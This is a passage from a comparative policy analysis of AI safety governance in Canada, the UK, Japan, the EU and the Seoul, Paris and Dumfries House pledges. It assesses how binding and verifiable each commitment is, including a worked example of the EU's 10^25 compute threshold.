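The Canadian government consulted on its code for about six weeks in August and September 2023 and heard from 92 respondents. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of the systems the code is meant for, and excludes tools for narrow, low-risk jobs such as correcting grammar. The G7 named no products, so a company can tell more easily whether the Canadian code is meant for it than whether the Hiroshima Code is.

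In the text of the code, the Government of Canada (2023) has signatories commit to working towards six outcomes:

- accountability: organisations understand their role, manage risks and share information with others that need it;
- safety: they assess risks and put safeguards in place before deployment;
- fairness and equity: they assess and address effects on fairness at different stages;
- transparency: they publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether the company has dealt with the risks;
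- human oversight and monitoring: they watch how people use a system after deployment and update it when risks appear;
- validity and robustness: systems work as intended and resist cyberattacks, and their makers understand how they behave in the situations they are likely to meet.

The government divided the 18 measures under these outcomes between developers and "managers", the organisations that run a system's operations. Sixteen apply to developers of systems that the public can use, twelve to developers of other systems, and five or six to managers. This division is the most useful part of the code, because the G7's principles for all AI actors leave deployers to work out which points concern them. The code also connects the two roles. If a chatbot gives wrong health advice, for example, the manager should adjust its own safeguards or report the incident to the developer, which should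 record it and update the system as needed.

Under the Canadian text, all developers should red-team their systems, test them in a wide variety of contexts before deployment and measure them against recognised benchmarks. They should commission third-party audits before a public release. The Hiroshima Code includes independent testing but no audits, so the Canadian text is more demanding here, although it does not specify what an auditor should examine.

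The Canadian code is much weaker on what testers should look for. Developers should assess "reasonably foreseeable" harms, including malicious use, but the code does not list specific dangers as the Hiroshima Code does. It does not mention biological weapons, self-copying models or model weights, although developers should assess cybersecurity risks in general.

Canada asks developers of publicly available systems to publish the systems' capabilities and limits, and to describe the types of training data they used, a step that the Hiroshima Code leaves optional. Canada also asks them to offer a free and reliable way to detect content their systems made, starting with sound and images.

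### Who signed, and who did not

The code has no penalties, and the government did not set up a way to check compliance. Its main practical effect comes from the public list of signatories, which has 46 names. The list does not include OpenAI, Midjourney, Google or Meta, which made the four systems the government gave as examples. It also does not include Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

Cohere, the Toronto company that builds foundation models, did sign, as did IBM and Salesforce. Many other signatories are more likely to use AI than to build it, including a bank, a charity for blind people and the body that regulates real estate brokers in Quebec. The "Scale AI" on the list is probably the Canadian innovation cluster, not the American data-labelling company that signed the White House commitments.

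Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible for the code, counted more than 30 signatories in November 2024 (*Question Period Note*, 2024). The Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) put the number at 46 in March 2025. It was still 46 in June 2026, according to Osman's *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (2026). Recruitment therefore seems to have stalled soon after the law that was supposed to follow the code failed to pass.

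### The death of AIDA

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required record-keeping, transparency and monitoring for "high-impact" AI systems. *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (Government of Canada, 2023) described the voluntary code as a "critical bridge" to AIDA. The government expected later regulations under AIDA to cover general-purpose systems and deal with much the same issues as the code.

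The House of Commons approved C-27 in principle in April 2023 and sent it to a committee, where it remained until Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and all its unfinished bills, so any successor to AIDA would have to start again, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, promised not to bring AIDA back and told Osman that the voluntary code would stay in place to encourage a corporate culture of responsibility. In June 2026 the government published a national AI strategy without a general AI law. In *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Fasken interprets this as a deliberate choice to use narrower tools, such as privacy law, online safety rules, standards and public procurement.

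Two of the narrower tools are bills from the same month. Bill C-36 would replace Canada's privacy law for businesses. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is best known for its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it also covers AI chatbot services. These services would have to intervene when a user is in crisis, and their chatbots could not pose as human, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). Fasken also lists requirements for safety plans, record-keeping and a way for users to report problems.

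Unlike the voluntary code, C-34 would let a new regulator issue binding orders and penalize companies that ignore their duties. Penalties could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of global revenue, as BetaKit reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026). Solomon spoke of fines in the billions, but the 3 percent limit would allow a fine of more than 1 billion dollars only for a company with more than about 33 billion dollars in revenue.

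The bill is still some way from becoming law. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November 2026, and criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill, had just defended it before the committee when MediaPolicy.ca published *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* on 5 December 2026. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Osman that the government would need at least 18 months after the bill's passage to create the regulator. On that estimate, the regulator could not enforce C-34 before mid-2028, even if Parliament passed it in January 2027.

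Martin-Bariteau also pointed out that the federal government had not explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves. The new bills deal with particular harms, such as sexual deepfakes or chatbots that respond badly to suicidal teenagers. The duties that Fasken lists do not include red-teaming a model before release or protecting its weights. Canada still addresses those only in its voluntary code, which most of the world's leading developers have not signed.

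The June strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, adds some capacity for testing. The Canadian government promises 50 million dollars to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly so that it can evaluate models, and plans a certification programme to help Canadians identify trustworthy AI products. Neither measure requires developers to hand over a model.

### The UK's nine processes

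The British government wrote for a smaller group. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and aimed it at the organisations building the most capable models. The document describes nine processes that such an organisation could include in its safety policy:

1. responsible capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what level of danger calls for which safeguards, and preparing to pause if they are not ready;
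2. model evaluations and red-teaming;
3. model reporting and information sharing;
4. security controls, including for model weights;
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities;
6. identifiers of AI-generated material;
7. research on the risks of AI;
8. preventing and monitoring misuse of models;
9. data input controls and audits.

Most of these processes have close equivalents in the Hiroshima Code, the main exceptions being the first and last. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the two texts highly compatible. Like the G7, the British government did not set a level of danger at which developers should stop, but its guidance describes how a developer can commit to its own capability thresholds before it knows how a model will perform. Committing early is an advantage because a company that has already spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

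The ninth process includes finding and removing training data that could give a model dangerous abilities. The G7 had dropped a similar idea from the final Hiroshima texts.

The British government recommended evaluating models at several stages, from training until after release, and giving independent evaluators access. Developers should look for dangerous capabilities and signs that a model is hard to control. The advice on publication is more cautious than in the Hiroshima Code. Developers should be open with the public about their general approach to risk, but can share sensitive details only with governments.

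Nothing in the document is compulsory, and the government presented the processes as early ideas that would change. But it also asked leading AI companies to publish their own safety policies under the nine headings before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. Readers could then compare the companies heading by heading, about a year and a half before the OECD published the first reports on the Hiroshima Code. The weakness was that the government asked only once and set no schedule for updates. The idea of published safety frameworks continued through the companies' pledges at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

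### The promised British bill

For AI other than frontier models, the UK relied on the regulators it already had. In a white paper of March 2023, the government asked them to apply five principles within their existing powers: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, would interpret the principles for banks. This approach works best for AI that a regulated business uses, but no single regulator is clearly responsible for a developer's decision to release a model with hacking abilities.

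The UK's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, said in that month's King's Speech that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The speech set out the government's legislative plans for the session, but these did not include an AI bill.

The British government's later policy concentrated on growth and security. In January 2025 it accepted all fifty recommendations of an action plan for wider use of AI, covering computing power, data and skills. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused the institute's public mandate on serious security risks. Two years after the King's Speech, it had not imposed the promised requirements. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions as of 15 August 2026, still describes the British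 approach as led by existing regulators and based on non-statutory principles.

### How Japan adopted the Hiroshima Principles

In April 2024 Japan's economy and communications ministries published the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which merged several older guidelines. The Guidelines cover businesses that develop AI, providers that build it into products and services, and companies that use it in their work. General principles such as safety, fairness and transparency apply to all three groups.

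In a separate part on advanced AI systems, the ministries reproduced the twelve Hiroshima principles for all AI actors and referred developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima Code. Japan's guidance for these developers on testing and publication is therefore essentially the same as the G7's, and it includes no capability thresholds.

A company does not break the law just by ignoring the Guidelines. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, written in late 2025, finds many of the same practices in Japan and the EU, including risk management and technical documentation, but different grounds for enforcement. In the EU, a company can face enforcement for skipping a process required for high-risk systems, while in Japan enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred and whether it breaks an existing law, for example on privacy, copyright or product safety.

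CSIS treats the choice as a matter of culture and regulatory policy, and considers neither approach superior. That view is fair for a hiring tool that turns out to discriminate, since a court can compensate the applicants afterwards. It is much less convincing for the worst risks in the Hiroshima Code. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, a penalty comes too late, and the state could have prevented the harm only through the missing safety test.

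### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The act set up an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister, which drafts a national AI plan, and it makes the state responsible for funding research, sharing data and computing facilities, and training people.

The Act requires little of companies. They should use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they should co-operate with national and local government measures. CSIS describes these as "duties to endeavor", which are common in Japanese law and set expectations without sanctions. Prabhakar and colleagues confirm that the Act contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

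The government gains some power to ask questions. It is to analyse cases where improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. According to CSIS, the government will avoid imposing heavy burdens or demanding excessive information, and will respect trade secrets. Prabhakar and colleagues say it can also publicly disclose non-compliance. CSIS mentions only guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures", so the power to name a company may rest on a broad reading of the Act. Being named could still hurt a large company with cautious Japanese customers more than a modest fine would.

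The Act is connected to the Hiroshima Process through the government's duties to draw up guidelines in line with international norms and to take an active part in forming those norms. This gives the G7 texts indirect force in Japanese law, since the obligation falls on the officials who write the guidelines and not on developers. CSIS suggests that the government could also use the Hiroshima Reporting Framework when it investigates advanced models. It could then use its statutory powers to follow up on companies' answers.

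The government adopted its first national plan and the new guidelines in December 2025, after CSIS had published its paper. Both left the system voluntary, and Prabhakar and colleagues found that it was still voluntary in August 2026.

### Where the comparisons of 2025 have dated

A developer could therefore release a powerful model in Canada, the United Kingdom and Japan by the end of 2026 without red-teaming it, and face no penalty in any of the three countries for that omission alone. If the developer had signed Canada's code, it would have broken a promise. In Japan, the government might give it advice.

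Readers of the comparative literature would have expected a different outcome. In a study published in February 2025, Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw momentum towards binding law and grouped Canada with the EU as developing a comprehensive statute. They thought AIDA could turn the principles of the Hiroshima Code into enforceable rules, but the bill had died when Parliament was prorogued a month before the study appeared.

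On Japan, the two scholars focus on a proposal that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published in February 2024. It would have required developers of advanced foundation models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of a model's specifications. The measures resembled the White House commitments, and the scholars expected the Hiroshima Code to help developers carry them out. The law that Japan passed three months after their article contains no such requirements.

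The UK government reportedly committed to updating *Emerging Processes* by the end of 2024. It does not appear to have published a new edition, so the British guidance on frontier AI still dates from when GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market.

Their finding that the national texts overlap with the Hiroshima Code has held up better, because it concerns what the texts recommend, not whether anyone must comply. Only one of the legal routes they identified for the Code in these three countries has become available. That route is in Japan, and it leads to more guidelines.

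## Pledges that companies sign by name: Seoul, Paris and Dumfries House

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are not on the public list of signatories to Canada's code, but all four signed an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Both pledges have a list of the companies that accepted them, which the Hiroshima Code lacks. A third text, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, seems to have participants rather than signatories, although news reports often say that companies signed it.

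### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 published the Hiroshima Code. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm but gave companies no specific duties.

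Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The article cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

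The UK and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, largely online, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on international cooperation, which the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they wanted to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, gives two examples of severe risks: models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in early 2025.

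The Hiroshima texts leave each developer to decide when a risk is unreasonable. Shared thresholds would have filled this large gap. The companies in Seoul promised to set their own thresholds without waiting for the ministers.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies signed on the first day: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that they come from the Middle East and Asia as well as Europe and the United States. Zhipu.ai is from China, whose government did not join the ministers' statement.

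More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A text on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at 20, including Nvidia.

The commitments have three intended outcomes, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes: companies should manage risks effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it. The first outcome contains the main promises. In simplified form, a signatory should:

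1. assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
3. explain how its safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds;
4. continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risks stay below them.

"In the extreme", the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Neither the White House commitments nor the Hiroshima Code includes a promise like this. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit in February 2025.

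Each company sets its own threshold, so the promise to stop is only as strict as the company makes it. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition, although they pledged to take input from outside parties such as governments. Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed the threshold, and they can withhold details from the public to protect sensitive commercial information.

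The model described earlier could find an unknown flaw in server software and write a program to exploit it. Under the Hiroshima Code, its developer could decide what counts as an unreasonable risk after seeing the test results, a month before launch. A Seoul signatory should have decided beforehand. If its framework classed that ability as intolerable without safeguards, the company would have to add effective ones or cancel the launch. But if the framework set the threshold at the ability to shut down a national power grid without human help, the same model might pass with no extra safeguards.

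The thresholds in the Seoul text concern risk, meaning how likely and how serious the harm is once safeguards are in place. Most companies instead set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. These are more practical because a test can show whether a model helps a novice with a step in making a weapon, but nobody can measure the yearly chance that someone will use the model in an attack. However, a company whose model crosses a capability threshold still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and that judgement is much harder for outsiders to check.

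### Which companies published frameworks, and how they changed them

At least twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft ready by the February deadline. The Seoul pledge did not prompt all twelve frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the summit.

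The frameworks differ a good deal in how much they would rule out. OpenAI's "Critical" level, like the Seoul promise, restricts development as well as release. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely" enable one of a list of catastrophes if the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", this commitment would not cover a model that adds to dangers already available elsewhere.

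Companies have also loosened their frameworks since Seoul. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its unconditional promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while less careful developers carried on. That may be true, but the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition when they bar a company from developing a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds.

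The Seoul text does not forbid companies from rewriting their frameworks, and some changes are improvements, because early thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built yet. But a company could raise a threshold the week before its new model would have crossed it and still claim to have kept its commitments. The commitments would be much stronger if changes that loosened a framework took effect only after a fixed period, or did not apply to models already in training.

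### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration refers to the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork.

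The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. In its strongest passage, all signatories jointly promise "to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, and the authorities are to oversee this with help from independent evaluators. The promise adds little to the law in countries with binding standards for frontier models. Canada signed the call but has no such standards, so there is not yet anything to comply with there.

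Developers' duties are weaker. They commit to disclose a model's capabilities, limits and known risks, much as in the Hiroshima Code. They also commit to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practices. Macron described the commitments more generously in a post that Stanciuc reproduces, writing that everyone had made commitments on better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

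The Paris signatories' most useful new promise is to build mechanisms that can stop a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". The Hiroshima Code has no explicit counterpart. The promise covers the period before release, when outsiders know least about a model, but not copies of published weights on other people's computers. It also does not specify when a company should use the mechanism, although the Seoul signatories promised to decide when to stop.

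Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards from open models. The declaration mentions abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, and the benefits of open-weight development, but it includes no specific precaution. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish some of their own, would probably have been reluctant to sign anything stronger.

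The section on incidents makes weaker commitments in its detailed paragraph than at its start. It first says that governments, researchers and developers are "committed to" sharing information and to early warning systems, and the declaration calls rapid alerts "essential". But in the detailed paragraph they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including cyber incidents, cases in which people lose control of an AI system, and warning signs of serious harm. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No office receives the alerts, and companies have no deadline for sending them.

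The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which might include red-teaming methods and stress-test results. Governments commit to offer employees and other whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone could check whether the repository and the channels exist, but the declaration sets no date for either.

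Stanciuc points out that it also sets no common risk limits. Two and a half years after the ministers in Seoul said they wanted shared thresholds, the Paris signatories again promised to establish "a common framework" for managing the risks of frontier models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked force.

### Who signed in Paris, and who stayed out

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already signed in Seoul, and the other five companies are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society and research organisations also signed, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation.

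According to the Canadian page, the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", and the published lists of endorsers differ. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Japan's position is unclear. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for closer cooperation on AI safety but had not signed the final document. The Dutch list probably deserves more weight because it is an official record. Ziegler may have relied on the first list, or the Dutch may have made a mistake.

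The wording also differs between copies of the pledge. In the Canadian copy, the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, add "verification" to that list. The difference is small, but a pledge that depends on who agreed to what needs one fixed text and one reliable list of signatories.

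The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta also did not sign, and neither list includes Amazon, Nvidia or xAI. All five companies had signed in Seoul, so they do not object to signing safety pledges in general. One possible reason is that the Seoul text let each company write its own rules, while the Paris text refers to standards and oversight by national authorities. The American government's position may also have mattered.

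### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises private discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks to draft a set of principles. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. The foundation wrote that it did not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

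Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. The table paraphrases each one and assesses whether its wording gives an outsider anything to verify.

| Principle | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is an essential engine of progress | Nothing; this is a belief about AI |
| 2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Nothing; it names no precaution |
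| 3. AI must serve people and the environment | Very little without a measure, such as a limit on energy use |
| 4. Power carries responsibility and should be accountable | Nothing; it does not name who holds a company to account |
| 5. Humans stay accountable where stakes are ultimate | Whether people can appeal to a human, given the detail below |
| 6. The principles cover the physical world too | Nothing; it only widens the scope of the others |
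| 7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Test results and published reports, but with no pass mark |
| 8. Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | Nothing without a definition of "fairly" |
| 9. AI should expand fulfilling work | Job figures, though not one developer's part in them |
| 10. AI should widen the benefits of education | Whether a company runs such programmes, but not how many it owes |

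Each principle also comes with "practical implications", according to a Politico report that Thesis9 relays. The clearest is that anyone affected by a high-stakes decision involving AI, for example in medicine, the courts, schools or security, should have a human to appeal to. A journalist could check that by asking a hospital or a court how such an appeal works, but the institution would have to provide it, and the developer's part is much less clear. Another passage says that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. A third says that data centres built without involving local communities may not be sustainable, which is closer to a prediction than a duty.

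The second principle matters most for a developer about to release a dangerous model, but it is among the emptiest. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the guidelines call for developers to address "potential existential risks". The principle contains no threshold, test or promise to stop, so a company could accept it and still release any model it considered prudent to release.

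Sources disagree about whether anyone signed the principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) says the principles carry no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement supports Faisal's account, since it refers only to "participants" from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said "we welcome" the principles, which expresses support but is not a promise to follow them.

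Thesis9 argues that the principles could still be useful, because campaigners and regulators can quote them at a company that welcomed them and then acted differently. This would work for the right to a human appeal, but it is hard to show that a company has broken a principle as general as prudence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

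### The Chinese companies' commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up teams to manage safety risks, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and invest in research on frontier safety.

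Much of this resembles the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code. The domestic pledge lacks the main element of the Seoul text, since the companies did not promise to publish thresholds or to hold back a model that crossed one. Zhipu.ai signed both pledges, so it also accepted the stricter Seoul promise. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul and cannot report on the Hiroshima Code, so the domestic pledge is its closest equivalent.

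### Precision, signatories and follow-up

| | Most precise promise | Who accepted it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Publish thresholds and hold back a model that cannot stay below them | 16 companies, later 20 | One deadline, in February 2025; no one checks compliance |
| China, December 2024 | Red-team models and set up safety teams | 17 companies | Left to an industry alliance |
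| Paris, November 2026 | Be able to shut down models, including in training | 10 companies on the first list | No deadlines; a promised repository of test results |
| Dumfries House, December 2026 | Human appeal in the most consequential decisions | Participants, but apparently no signatories | None |

The Seoul commitments are the most precise of the four and the most widely signed, so companies do not simply prefer the vaguest text. They may have accepted the precise promise because they could choose the threshold. Seoul is also the only one of the three international texts with a deadline, which was the French summit. The deadline probably helped, since several companies, including Meta and Amazon, published their first frameworks in the days before the summit.

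In September 2026 the White House and major AI developers agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which also sets deadlines. LaCasse, citing Semafor, reports that companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. They are to add internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will be able to check at least whether the partnerships and committees exist. It is not known what will happen to a company that misses either date.

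## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission can fine developers that break the EU AI Act, whereas breaking the Seoul promises may damage their reputation. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Yet the most detailed instructions for developers are in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

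The Act sets binding duties, and the voluntary code describes ways to meet them. For example, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but it does not define "adequate". A developer that adopts the measures in the code can point to it when the Commission asks how the developer complies. Developers can also use other measures, as long as the protection is adequate.

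Most of the Act's requirements concern "high-risk" AI systems, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain, and it also bans some uses of AI. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider is an organisation that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.

### What the Act requires of model providers

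Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as it stood in July 2026:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it over if the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI models, asks for it;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
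- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including with owners' refusals to let others mine their works for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models released with their weights under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The fourth duty goes further than the Hiroshima Code, which makes transparency about training data optional. A publisher can now check the summary for signs that a developer used its website, although developers using the official template list their largest web sources, not individual books.

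The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that arises from the abilities of the most capable models. *Article 55*, in the unofficial copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four extra duties for providers of such models. They must evaluate the model, including through red-teaming; assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

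These four duties are hardly more detailed than the Hiroshima Code, and in places less detailed, but unlike the Code they are legally binding on providers.

### Counting to 10²⁵

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

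Developers can estimate the figure before they start. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight in the model and each token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 72 percent of the threshold, but the count is cumulative. Under a passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before deployment. If the company spent another 2 × 10²⁴ operations on synthetic data and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on fine-tuning, the total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply. The company would then have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. For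 comparison, Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers explains that a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power that went into the original model, far more than a bank would use to fine-tune a chatbot.

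Developers can apply the threshold without the guesswork that the G7's phrase "most advanced AI systems" involves. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Under the Act, the Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. By July 2026 it had not changed the threshold.

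### The three chapters of the code

The code was due on 2 May 2025 but came out ten weeks late. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society contributed to the drafts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose a systemic risk.

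*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code's chapters measure by measure. Under the transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form about each model, update it and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. Companies that build on the model can request the information and should receive it within 14 days, but the public has no such right.

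The copyright chapter is mostly about how companies collect training data. Their web crawlers should obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers may not read, and should avoid sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright. Signatories also take steps to prevent their models from producing infringing copies and name a contact for complaints from copyright owners.

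Signatories to the safety and security chapter write a safety framework, much as the companies did after the Seoul summit. They must complete it at least two weeks before they release the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. They then identify and analyse risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable and add safeguards.

### What a signature is worth

On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed the code as an official way to show compliance. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act provides a basis for smaller fines because it requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. In its *General FAQ* on the code, the Commission also promises signatories the vaguer benefit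 of "increased trust".

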